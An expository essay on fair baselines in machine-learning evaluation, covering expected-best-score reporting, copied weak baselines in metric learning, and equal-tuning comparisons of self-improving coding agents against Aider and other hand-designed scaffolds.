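Random search with 8 designs and random search with 300 are really different baselines, and a paper that reports only the best score hides which one it used. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of tries. If V is the score of one random try, the expected best of n independent tries is

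E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all possible scores v. The best of n tries is at most v only if every one of them is, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all of them fall below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v.

Here is an invented example with accuracies, where higher is better. Method A scores 50% or 54%, with equal probability. Method B is harder to tune and scores 40% four times out of five and 60% the rest of the time. For two tries of method B, the formula gives

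40 × 0.8² + 60 × (1 − 0.8²) = 25.6 + 21.6 = 47.2

| Tries (n) | Method A: expected best (%) | Method B: expected best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 53.9 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| 20 | 54.0 | 59.8 |

Method A does better than method B when each gets up to five tries, and worse when each gets six or more. Suppose researchers introduce method A and give it 20 tries, but give their baseline, method B, only two. On average, they would report a 6.8-point lead for method A, even though it is 5.8 points worse when both get 20 tries.

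Dodge and colleagues found such a reversal in a real task, sorting film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network for budgets of up to about ten tries, but lower expected accuracy for larger budgets. Readers usually can't check for this, since only 10% of a random sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a major conference on language processing, gave the number of tries.

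A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be valid if the method with fewer trials wins, because giving it more trials would not change the result. Dodge and colleagues apply this to the LSTM that had about 1,500 tuning trials. A new design that beats this LSTM with less tuning has produced meaningful evidence in its favor, but one that loses might only need more tuning.

Researchers estimate the probabilities in the formula from the tries they have made, using the share that scored at most v. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the formula's result is then too low on average when n is above one, and they offered an unbiased version. In one of their simulations with 25 observed tries, the original formula ranked the wrong network first for n of 20 or more. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance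 and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased version varies more from sample to sample and picked the worse of two models more often in their tests. They still recommend the original. Making many more tries than the largest n in the report reduces the error of either formula.

The formula assumes independent attempts, as in random search. In a self-improvement run, each agent descends from earlier ones, so the formula doesn't directly apply, but researchers can still compare whole runs by the number of attempts they used.

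### What retuning could not reverse

In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that processes all the words of a passage together and can relate any word directly to any other. Transformers overtook LSTMs on the main language-modelling benchmarks within a few years, and nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. Melis and colleagues had refuted two particular comparisons, and their results did not suggest that a better design was impossible.

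They attributed the false results to how small the differences between models had become. When neural networks first replaced older language models, the gains were so large that careless tuning could hardly have produced them. Zoph and Le's list of Penn Treebank scores starts with a model based on counts of word sequences, at 141.2, while a medium-sized LSTM from 2014 scored 82.7. This gap of 58.5 points is more than five times what the LSTM later gained from retuning. The machine-designed cell had beaten the previous best by only 3.6 points, about a third of the gain from retuning.

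## Metric learning: claimed gains re-measured under equal conditions

Retuning the LSTM overturned two comparisons. A 2020 re-evaluation of metric learning, a branch of image recognition, cast doubt on most of the progress the whole field had reported over four years.

### Searching photographs by similarity

Suppose someone photographs a bird and wants to find other pictures of the same species. A metric-learning system uses a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same species get embeddings that are close together. To search, the system embeds the new photograph and returns the photographs with the closest embeddings. This can work even for species that weren't in the training data, which a classifier with a fixed list of species can't identify.

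Much of the research was about the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. The two classic ones date from 2006. The contrastive loss works on pairs of photographs:

loss = max(0, d_same − m₁) + max(0, m₂ − d_diff)

Here d_same is the distance between two photographs of the same species, and d_diff is the distance between photographs of different species. The loss is zero once the first is below the threshold m₁ and the second is above m₂. The triplet loss compares one photograph with two others, one of the same species and one of a different species:

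loss = max(0, d_same − d_diff + m)

This only requires the photograph of the other species to be farther away by a margin m.

Researchers mostly used three benchmarks: 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, 16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car, and 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products sold on eBay. The network trains on half the classes and is tested on the other half. The main score, Recall@1, is the share of test photographs whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

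### A baseline of 26.4%

*Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (Song, Xiang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a new loss and compared it with the two classic ones. On bird images, the contrastive loss scored 26.4%, the triplet loss 36.1% and the new loss 47.2%.

The paper's versions of the classic losses used little of the available information. Of the 8,128 possible pairs in a batch of 128 photographs, the contrastive loss used 64, while the new loss used them all. Using every pair was the paper's main idea, so the comparison was a reasonable test of it, but the contrastive loss can use every pair too.

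The 26.4% should have looked odd, because training with the contrastive loss had apparently made the network much worse. The network, GoogLeNet, had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) later tested it with no training on birds, and it scored 41.1%. That test used embeddings of 512 numbers and the 26.4% came from embeddings of 128, but this probably explains little of the gap, since shrinking a similar network's embeddings from 512 to 128 lowered its score on birds by only half a point.

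Other researchers copied the number anyway. The online supplement to *A Metric Learning Reality Check* lists the same 26.4% in four later papers, published between 2016 and 2019. *Contrastive Bayesian Analysis for Deep Metric Learning* (2022) repeated it seven years after it first appeared. Another set of scores for the triplet loss (35.9% on birds, 45.1% on cars and 53.9% on products) appeared in one paper in 2018 and two in 2019. *Construct Informative Triplet with Two-stage Hard-sample Generation* (2021) repeats all three scores and credits them to one of the 2019 papers, which had itself copied them.

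Better numbers were available. *Hard-Aware Deeply Cascaded Embedding* (2016) even contains both kinds. Its comparison with earlier work gives the contrastive loss a copied 21.7% on cars, and the new method 73.7%. In a separate table, the contrastive loss scores 56.0% when it uses all the pairs in a batch, and 67.6% when training also concentrates on the hardest pairs. The new method scores 71.4% with embeddings of the same size and 73.7% with embeddings three times as long. So the 52-point rise over the copied score breaks down like this:

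73.7 − 21.7 = (67.6 − 21.7) + (71.4 − 67.6) + (73.7 − 71.4) = 45.9 + 3.8 + 2.3

Nearly 46 points are recovered gain, 3.8 come from the new method and 2.3 from longer embeddings. Triplet loss results on birds followed a similar pattern. *Deep Metric Learning with Hierarchical Triplet Loss* (2018) reports 55.9% for its own triplet baseline, almost 20 points above the copied 36.1%, partly because of a stronger network. Its new method added 1.2 points to that baseline.

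A score copied from an older paper doesn't include later improvements in networks, image processing and the choice of training pairs. Each new method compared with that score can therefore show a large gain over the classic losses, even if its own loss function is no better. This can go on for years without anyone cheating, because copying a score saves work and looks fair when the score comes from someone else's paper.

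The Huxley-Gödel Machine and ELITE papers inherited a weak baseline in a different way, by rerunning the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent.

### Flaws in the comparisons

Musgrave and colleagues found that new methods often had advantages besides their loss functions. Before any training on birds, the BN-Inception network scored 10 points higher than GoogLeNet. Their supplement lists seven papers from 2017 to 2019 that used a stronger network than most or all of their rivals without making this clear.

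Longer embeddings also raise scores. *Deep Metric Learning using Similarities from Nonlinear Rank Approximations* (2019) reran earlier losses because their published results were "incomparable". The loss from Song and colleagues scored 45.7% on bird images with embeddings of 64 numbers and 55.7% with 512.

Some papers had advantages that appeared only in their code. Four described a simple way of cropping the training images but used a more elaborate one that reduces overfitting. Another unreported setting added 2 points on the bird dataset, according to a comment in a 2019 paper's code.

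The papers also had no separate validation set and chose settings on the test data instead. Many checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest. That score is partly luck, as is the score of the best agent from a self-improvement run.

Musgrave and colleagues don't measure how much this practice inflated scores, but their repeated runs give an idea of how much scores varied by chance. Identical runs on birds typically had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the best of ten would beat the average by a little over half a point. That is far less than the 20 or 30 points that a copied baseline could add, but it matters more for comparisons between recent methods, which often differed by only a few points. Tuning on the test classes could add more.

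Their last complaint is about the accuracy measures. Recall@1 checks only the first result, so a search that returns one photograph of the right species followed by nine wrong ones gets full marks, the same as a search that gets all ten right. Another common measure, normalized mutual information, compares clusters of the embeddings with the true classes. It tends to be high when there are many classes, and even a GoogLeNet with random parameters scored 81.2 out of 100 on the product photographs.

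Musgrave and colleagues prefer MAP@R. If R other photographs show the right species, the measure looks at the R nearest results:

MAP@R = (1/R) × Σ P(i)

The sum runs over positions i from 1 to R. If result i is correct, P(i) is the share of the first i results that are correct. Otherwise, P(i) is zero. With R = 10, the search with one correct result scores 10% and the perfect search scores 100%.

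### One procedure for 14 methods

Musgrave and colleagues then tested 14 methods with the same network, embedding size, image cropping and optimizer. An automatic tuner tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark. To score a combination, they divided the training classes into four groups, trained on three and measured accuracy on the fourth, repeating this until each group had been the validation set. The search took 8,400 training runs and did not use the test classes. The researchers then trained each method ten more times with its best settings and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval.

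The table gives Recall@1 for some of the methods, with 128-dimensional embeddings. The copied scores come from GoogLeNet and the others from BN-Inception.

| Loss | Year | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Products (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, copied score | 2006 | 26.4 | 21.7 | 42.0 |
| Triplet, copied score | 2006 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| None (network trained only on ImageNet) | – | 50.5 | 43.3 | 47.3 |
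| Contrastive, re-measured | 2006 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| Triplet, re-measured | 2006 | 55.8 | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 57.9 | 73.5 | 71.3 |
| Normalized softmax | 2017 | 58.8 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 59.6 | 74.7 | 70.7 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 60.2 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 59.9 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Many papers had claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. Here is the average for the newer methods in the re-evaluation, leaving out FastAP, which did unusually badly:

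| Compared with | Claimed | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | over 100% | −2.6% | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Triplet loss | nearly 50% | +4.3% | +8.7% | +3.9% |

Musgrave and colleagues call the real improvements "marginal at best". That is true for the bird dataset, where the best newer loss leads the contrastive loss by 0.4 points, but a little harsh for the car dataset, where CosFace leads by 4.9 points and the confidence intervals are far apart. Some newer losses were better on some data, but by much less than their papers suggested.

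### Were the settings fair to the newer losses?

Using one network and one learning rate for every method could favour some losses over others. In the supplement, Musgrave and colleagues answer that no theory predicts which losses would benefit from a change, and that tuning everything would make the search too large. They did accept one such objection, that their batches of 32 photographs contain few pairs, which could hold back losses that compare photographs with each other. When they used batches of 256 on the bird dataset, the results were roughly the same, except that FastAP improved significantly and caught up with the rest, so the smaller batches had put at least one newer method at a disadvantage.

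The 2020 blog post *In deep metric learning, The improvements over time have been marginal?* objects that the field had made important advances that seem trivial only in hindsight, such as using all the pairs in a batch and choosing informative examples. These advances get little credit in the re-evaluation because it compares loss functions and trains even the contrastive loss, a formula from 2006, with the methods of 2020.

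*Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that papers often credited new loss functions for improvements that came from better training. With randomly chosen triplets, the triplet loss scored 58.5% on birds, 70.6% on cars and 67.9% on products. Choosing the triplets by distance raised these scores to 62.9%, 79.1% and 77.4%. The margin loss, one of the two best on average, scored 63.1% on birds, only 0.2 points higher than the triplet loss with triplets chosen by distance.

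### Other re-evaluations and later practice

Roth and colleagues, working independently of Musgrave and colleagues, also concluded that the methods were much closer in performance than the literature suggested. They averaged five runs per method, but tuned each loss with only a small search around its published settings.

An earlier re-evaluation agrees only in part. Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju (2019), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms*, tested 12 methods and found that several older ones did much better than believed. But they considered the triplet loss so poor that future papers need not compare against it. On cars, published scores had put it 30 points behind normalized softmax. Fehérvári and colleagues measured a gap of 16 points, and Musgrave and colleagues measured 7. The two studies used different embedding sizes and ways of choosing triplets, so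 the remaining gap seems to depend on how the triplet loss is trained. Musgrave and colleagues also point out that the earlier study didn't address tuning on test data.

Some researchers took the result into account. *Hotel Recognition via Latent Image Embedding* (2021) cites it and builds a new loss by adding the contrastive and triplet losses. *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2022) reuses the trained networks that Musgrave and colleagues released, which avoids copied scores. The 2022 paper that reprinted the 26.4% at least lists the network and embedding size for each method, so readers can see some of the differences.

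DeMoor and Prevost (2024), in *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning*, applied nearly the same procedure to their own new loss and several older ones. In the original procedure, each network trains on only three quarters of the training classes, and the longer embeddings come from joining the outputs of four networks. DeMoor and Prevost also tested a single network trained on all the training classes. On birds, the contrastive loss was 0.8 points behind CosFace with four networks and 3.8 points behind with one. The near-tie between old and new losses therefore depends partly on the procedure. However, they reused settings tuned for shorter embeddings in the single-network test, which may be why one loss from 2019 fell from 89.6% to 61.4% on cars.

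With joined embeddings and equal tuning, the paper's new loss scored 69.6% on birds, 2.4 points above the next best loss. On cars it was 0.7 points behind CosFace, and on products it was 0.4 points behind ProxyNCA, a loss from 2017.

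## Aider on the Polyglot benchmark: giving a hand-designed agent equal tuning

Musgrave and colleagues gave each metric-learning method the same 50 tuning trials. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's second experiment, on the Polyglot programming exercises, the search tried 80 new agents. By contrast, the paper mentions no tuning of Aider, the hand-designed agent used for comparison. Aider is an open-source tool for programming with a language model, and its developer created Polyglot to test models in Aider.

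Zhang and colleagues write that their evolved agent "far surpasses Aider". That may be true under the test's rules, but those rules suited the evolved agent better than Aider.

### Scores on Polyglot

In this experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet modified the agents and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the exercises. On the 50 exercises that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% (7 solved) to 38.0% (19 solved), a gain of 24 points. On all 225, it rose from 14.2% (32 solved) to 30.7% (69 solved). If the agents solved the same exercises in both tests, their score on the other 175, which mostly played no part in the search, rose from about 14% to 29%, a gain of about 14 points.

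Three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 38.0% doesn't look like a lucky run. Those figures fit scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. Among the reduced versions, always choosing the best agent as the parent gave 30.0%, and letting the starting agent make every edit gave 28.0%. Without an archive, the search ended at its starting score of 14.0%.

Later papers used the same benchmark and model. *Hyperagents* reported a rise from 8.4% to 26.7%. In *MetaShare*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reran the *Hyperagents* method as a baseline for their own, which keeps a shared list of earlier modifications and how much each one helped or hurt.

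| Agent, solving all 225 exercises with o3-mini | Start (%) | Final (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, evolved on Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 | 14.7 |
| Hyperagents | 8.4 | 26.7 | 18.3 |
| Hyperagents, rerun for *MetaShare* | not reported | 28 | – |
| MetaShare | not reported | 34 | – |

Hyperagents improved the most but had the lowest final score, because its starting agent was the weakest. The rerun used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the modifications because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer supported, but this much newer model hardly changed the result.

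The table still needs a row for a hand-designed agent with o3-mini. Bhutani and colleagues plot hand-designed baselines for paper review, robotics and mathematics grading, but none for Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues measured Aider on the same exercises as their own agents, but they show the result only as a dotted line in a plot. Their appendix gives OpenHands' score and model, but its entry on Aider gives neither.

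According to the text, Aider scored higher than the starting agent's 14% on the 50 exercises and far below the evolved agent's 38%. If Aider scored 20%, the first 6 points of the 24-point rise would only bring the agent level with Aider, and the other 18 would be improvement beyond it. If Aider scored 30%, the split would be 16 and 8.

### One try without feedback

Aider's own leaderboard also counts exercises solved on a second try, which the model makes after seeing the test errors. With GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, Aider solved 88.0% of the exercises within two tries, according to Steel.dev's *Aider*, a page that tracks the leaderboard. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) gives the first-try score as 52.0%. These scores correspond to 198 and 117 of the 225 exercises, so the second try solved 81 of the 108 that had failed.

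Zhang and colleagues counted only the first try, which they consider closer to real programming. Their view has some merit, because a programmer rarely has a complete set of correct tests for code that doesn't exist yet. But Aider users can run the program and paste in the error message, and the second try imitates that.

The rule also affects the two kinds of agent differently. An agent with a command line can write and run its own tests and correct its code before submitting its one answer. The agent evolved on SWE-bench can also write three candidate solutions and choose among them. In the standard procedure, as Epoch AI describes it, Aider's first try is roughly a single reply, and the model gets feedback from running its code only through the error messages it sees before the second try. Without a second try, Aider gets none of this feedback, while the evolved agent can still produce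 its own.

An agent can fairly win because its scaffold lets it run code. But an engineer preparing Aider for a test with one try would probably let the model run its code before submitting it. Without that change, the result shows only that Aider's standard setup does badly under rules it wasn't built for, not how well a person could adapt it to them.

### A comparison with different models

Weng and colleagues also compared an evolved agent with Aider. Their system modifies two agents at a time and lets each learn from the other's logs and code changes. The evolved agent scored 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with Aider's 52.0%, and they presented this as evidence that it surpassed human design.

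The 36-point lead combines the effects of several differences. The evolved agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last part of its run, while Aider used GPT-5. The tasks also differed. Bhutani and colleagues describe the evolved agent's 88.3% as a result on 60 exercises, which matches 53 out of 60, whereas Aider's 52.0% covers all 225. Ten of those 60 had also been used to guide the search. The evolved agent might still win by a wide margin with everything matched, but we can't estimate that margin from this comparison.

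On SWE-bench Verified, a score with the same model is available, though Weng and colleagues compared their agent with OpenHands running on GPT-5. Their agent rose from 20.0% to 71.0%. Mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line agent, had scored 70.6% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet:

71.0 − 20.0 = (70.6 − 20.0) + (71.0 − 70.6) = 50.6 + 0.4

Almost the whole rise is recovered gain. Some of the rise may also come from switching to a larger model, because the first two thirds of the run used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

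### How much of the gain was tuning?

A search on Polyglot could raise the score by finding a better general design, or by fitting the agent to this particular benchmark. Zhang and colleagues have a useful test of this. They took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench, with no access to Polyglot, and it scored 28.9%. The rise on Polyglot therefore splits in another way:

30.7 − 14.2 = (28.9 − 14.2) + (30.7 − 28.9) = 14.7 + 1.8

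Searching on Polyglot raised the score by only 1.8 points more than searching on SWE-bench, a difference of four exercises that is well within the noise. In another experiment, an agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all the languages, and it still clearly beat Aider. So the evolved agent's lead over Aider probably doesn't come mainly from fitting Polyglot's exercises.

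The gain with o3-mini may have come from fitting the agent to that model, though. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent already scored 32.0%, more than the evolved agent did with o3-mini. The modifications that more than doubled o3-mini's score raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to only 33.3%, a gain of three exercises. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet the gain was again about a point, from 35.6% to 36.8%.

The most likely explanation is that o3-mini had some trouble with the starting agent that the Claude models didn't have. For instance, it may often have stopped without changing any code. The SWE-bench agent starts over when that happens, which would explain why that agent helped o3-mini even though it had never run on Polyglot. Counting the empty answers in the starting agent's logs would test this guess.

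Agent developers normally match a scaffold to a model, and Aider's developers do too. Steel.dev lists a separate edit format (the form in which a model must write its changes) for each model. GPT-5 writes only the differences from the old code, while Gemini 2.5 Pro uses a variant of that format. Even with its chosen format, GPT-5 at high effort produced well-formed edits only 91.6% of the time, so fixing malformed edits may raise its score without any new idea.

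Tuning for one benchmark doesn't always help on another, so a hand-designed agent with an excellent record can still need tuning for the benchmark it is being tested on. OpenHands usually beat lighter agents on SWE-bench, but Dai and colleagues found that it did worse than a light agent on Polyglot.

### A protocol for equal tuning

For the Polyglot experiment, equal tuning would look like this:

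1. **Fix the conditions.** Both agents use o3-mini at the same reasoning effort, with the same time limit, one answer per exercise and no results from the hidden tests. If one agent can run code, the other may be changed so that it can too.
2. **Use the same search tasks.** The Darwin Gödel Machine's lists of 10 and 50 exercises share one, so there are 59 different exercises for tuning and 166 left for the final test.
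3. **Test the same number of variants.** The search produced 80 new agents, so Aider gets up to 80 variants. Each goes through the same stages, with ten exercises first and 50 more if it solves over 40% of those.
4. **Choose the winner by the same rule.** The variant with the highest score on the 50 exercises wins, even if the engineers prefer another.
5. **Test on the held-out tasks.** The original Aider, the tuned Aider, the starting agent and the evolved agent each run several times on the 166 remaining exercises.

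Including the original Aider in the last step shows how much tuning raised the score. Suppose the original scored 20%, the tuned version 27% and the evolved agent 30%. The evolved agent would lead the original by 10 points but the tuned version by only 3. Testing against the original alone would credit the search with 7 points that ordinary tuning also provides. With 166 exercises and one run per agent, a 3-point lead would be less than one standard error, which is too small to show that either agent is better.

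Bhutani and colleagues come fairly close to steps 1 and 3 when they compare their method, MetaShare, with Hyperagents. MetaShare proposes three modifications in each round and tests one, while the Hyperagents baseline proposes only one, so the researchers also ran a version with three proposals and no shared list. It scored 28%, the same as the baseline, so the extra proposals didn't explain MetaShare's lead.

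Their other headline result shows why the model has to stay fixed. MetaShare reached 45% when it could change which model solved the exercises, and 34% when it had to keep o3-mini:

45 − 28 = (34 − 28) + (45 − 34) = 6 + 11

So 11 of the 17 points came with the change of model. The baseline was also allowed to switch models and never did, so this gain is fair evidence for MetaShare's search, but not for a better o3-mini scaffold.

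Their Polyglot result falls short on step 5 because they chose the best agent on 60 exercises and then tested it on all 225, including those 60. They say so plainly, and reporting the score on the other 165 separately would solve the problem without any new runs.

The protocol is cheap to run. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 Polyglot exercises cost about $5 with o3-mini, so testing 80 variants would cost at most about $400. Five final runs of all four agents would add less than $300. These figures exclude the cost of writing the variants, and Aider might use more or fewer tokens per exercise than the agents used for the estimate.

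### Who does the tuning

Aider's variants could come from an automatic prompt optimiser, in which a language model rewrites the instructions, tests each version and keeps the best. Zhang and colleagues cite several such systems, including TextGrad, but don't use one as a baseline. An optimiser makes it easy to count the tries and repeat the whole procedure. But it usually changes only the wording, while the Darwin Gödel Machine could also change tools and the order of steps, so Aider would still be at a disadvantage if it needed a new tool.

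Engineers can change anything, but their effort is harder to measure. An hour of an expert's time may be worth more than 20 blind attempts, and an expert who already knows Polyglot starts with knowledge that the search had to find. The same limit on tested variants should therefore apply, and the engineers should also log their hours. Another option is to give the engineers and the search equal budgets in money. At an assumed $100 an hour, the $22,000 spent on the SWE-bench search would pay for 220 hours of work, or five and a half 40-hour weeks.

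The log should also include small decisions. Bhutani and colleagues list the settings they varied while developing MetaShare: the number of proposals, a similarity threshold that they picked from two values after one or two short runs, and the temperatures for each kind of task. A similar list for the baseline would let readers check whether both systems were tuned with similar care.

People can still improve a competent scaffold a good deal. For example, the hand-designed SWE-Doctor added 8.9 points to mini-SWE-agent's average score on SWE-bench Pro tasks. SWE-Doctor is a new method and not just tuning, so its gain doesn't predict how much Aider would improve with tuning. But the result makes it risky to treat an unmodified public agent as the limit of human design.

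### Years of work on Aider

One could object that Aider has already had far more tuning than any search provides. Zhang and colleagues point out that people had continuously developed it and tested it against Polyglot for over a year. Trying another 80 variants of it would then add to that advantage.

The year is a doubtful measure of the work done on this benchmark. Polyglot was announced on 21 December 2024, less than four months before the same paper's leaderboard snapshot of 16 April 2025. Much of the testing was also meant to find the best model by running many of them in Aider, so a new row on the leaderboard needn't involve any improvement to Aider itself.

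The earlier work on Aider was also aimed at interactive use. A blog post by Aider (2024) announced a score of 26.3% on SWE-bench Lite, ahead of the previous best of 20.3%, and described the tool under the heading "Interactive, not agentic". Years spent making a tool pleasant and reliable for its users may do little for its score when it runs without one. A comparison under equal tuning should count only the hours spent on Polyglot with o3-mini and a single try, and there may have been very few of those.

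The LSTM is a useful precedent because, after 20 years of work on it, researchers hadn't found good settings for the particular test on which newer designs were beating it.

Total past effort does matter for a claim about saving labour. A search that can turn a crude agent into one as good as Aider in days saves a lot of labour, and tuning Aider further wouldn't change that. But the search also drew on past work, because the models that wrote its modifications had learned from decades of published code, which may well have included Aider's.

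## Harness evolution tested against simpler uses of the same attempts

Equal tuning would give Aider as many tested variants as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. A simpler comparison needs no variants and instead gives the search's attempts to the starting agent, so that it can try each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison. "Harness evolution" is the paper's term for methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's scaffold in response to its results. The paper responded mainly to systems from spring 2026, including Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the two rivals in the ModularRSI paper.

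### Two claims on Terminal-Bench 2

Both systems reported results on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, such as building a compiler or recovering a damaged database.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent read the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold before writing the next one. The search began with two hand-designed agents, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, which scored 62.9% and 74.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. The final agent scored 76.4%, which is 1.7 points, or one to two tasks, more than Terminus-KIRA. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, against 33.7% for Terminus-KIRA and 35.5% for Goose, the best hand-designed agent on the leaderboard with that model.

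Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that the new scaffolds "surpass the best hand-engineered baselines". With Opus 4.6, this is true only if one leaves out ForgeCode, which scored 81.8% on the leaderboard. They explain that they couldn't reproduce that score from ForgeCode's public code.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started from an agent with nothing but a Bash tool. They argue that if the starting agent already suited the benchmark, nobody could tell whether a gain came from the search or from the start. Their agent was minimal but not weak. With GPT-5.4 it scored 69.7%, ahead of Terminus-2 (62.9%) and OpenCode (47.2%) and close to OpenAI's Codex (71.9%). After ten rounds the score was 77.0%. With Codex as the reference agent, the rise splits like this:

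77.0 − 69.7 = (71.9 − 69.7) + (77.0 − 71.9) = 2.2 + 5.1

So both papers avoid the fault of the Darwin Gödel Machine comparison, and most of AHE's gain lies beyond the reference.

Their weakness is that both searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, much as the metric-learning papers tuned on test data. Lee and colleagues openly defend this: they treat the benchmark as a "discovery problem", point out that other teams also tune repeatedly on it, and say that splitting such a small set would have weakened the search. They also checked the new scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks.

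AHE made two attempts per task in each of ten rounds, for a total of 20 graded attempts at every task, and Lin and colleagues reported the best round. Adding only the evolved memory, a list of 12 lessons, to the starting agent produced 5.6 points of the 7.3-point gain. One lesson concerns cancelling jobs that are queued over a limit, and one of the 89 tasks is called `cancel-async-tasks`. The lesson may be good general advice, but a score on the same tasks can't show that. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search hadn't used, the evolved agent scored 75.6% and the starting agent 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500. The evolved scaffold gained 5.1 to 10.1 points with models from three other developers, but on the same 89 tasks used to evolve it.

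Lee and colleagues used held-out tests for their other two applications. In text classification, their scaffold scored 48.6% on test data, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier method. They also tried writing the same number of candidate scaffolds without learning from earlier ones. The best of those scored 44.2% on the search data, compared with 56.7% for their search method, Meta-Harness. In olympiad mathematics, a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems gained 4.7 points over no lookup, averaged over five models. An off-the-shelf lookup method that fetched five problems gained 4.0 points over the same baseline.

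### Five attempts, used in four ways

Neither paper asked how many of the 89 tasks the starting agent would solve if it simply tried again. Wang and colleagues gave four methods five attempts per task, all beginning with AHE's Bash-only agent:

- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts with the same scaffold.
- **Sequential refinement** also keeps the scaffold, but the agent reads a summary of its previous attempt before trying again.
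- **Harness evolution** tries each task once, rewrites the scaffold on the basis of all the results, and repeats this until it has tried five scaffolds. Every task shares the same scaffold. Wang and colleagues used AHE for this.
- **Harness scaling** also rewrites the scaffold between attempts, but separately for each task.

The experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision that fixes 28 of the original 89 tasks, and averaged results over two runs. In one experiment, the methods never saw the results of the benchmark's tests. When attempts ran in parallel, the model picked the one it judged best, and the other methods submitted their last attempt. In the second, each method used the test results to guide its attempts and select its final answer.

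| Method | No test results (%) | With test results (%) | Solved in any of five attempts, with test results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

The scores are averages over the three models. The starting agent has two scores because Wang and colleagues ran it again for the second experiment. GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% the first time and 56.9% the second, which gives an idea of the noise.

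Without access to test results, parallel sampling raised the score by 4.1 points and helped all three models, while harness evolution barely changed the score. With GPT-5.4, evolution lowered it from 75.3% to 69.7%. The comparison is fair because anyone can ask a model to try five times and choose its best answer. But we can learn little from it about AHE as Lin and colleagues ran it, because their search relied on the graders' results.

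### What the grader contributes

With access to test results, parallel sampling scores 82.0% and the evolved scaffold 69.7%, but these figures measure different things, even though Wang and colleagues call both pass@1. Parallel sampling submits a passing attempt if any of its five attempts passes the tests, so 82.0% is the share of tasks solved at least once in five tries, which is why the same number appears in the last column. The evolved scaffold's 69.7% comes from one attempt per task, using the best of the five scaffolds.

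It is more even-handed to count a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded, for both methods:

| Model | Starting agent, one attempt (%) | Any of five attempts, same scaffold (%) | Any of five attempts, evolving scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9 | 74.1 | 64.6 |

The average gap shrinks to 3.0 points, and all of it comes from GPT-5.4 mini. The two stronger models solved about as many tasks in five attempts with the original scaffold as in five with a changing one, so the extra attempts explain their gain as well as the scaffold changes do.

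Whether this test is fair depends on what the scaffold is for. If the aim is to solve these 89 tasks by any means, repeated sampling with the grader is the right baseline, and harness evolution has no advantage over it. But a reusable scaffold is meant for new tasks, which often have no tests to identify a correct answer and which the user wants solved at the first attempt. Sampling on old tasks doesn't help with that, so a reusable scaffold should be compared with the starting agent on new tasks, at one attempt each, rather than with the 82.0%.

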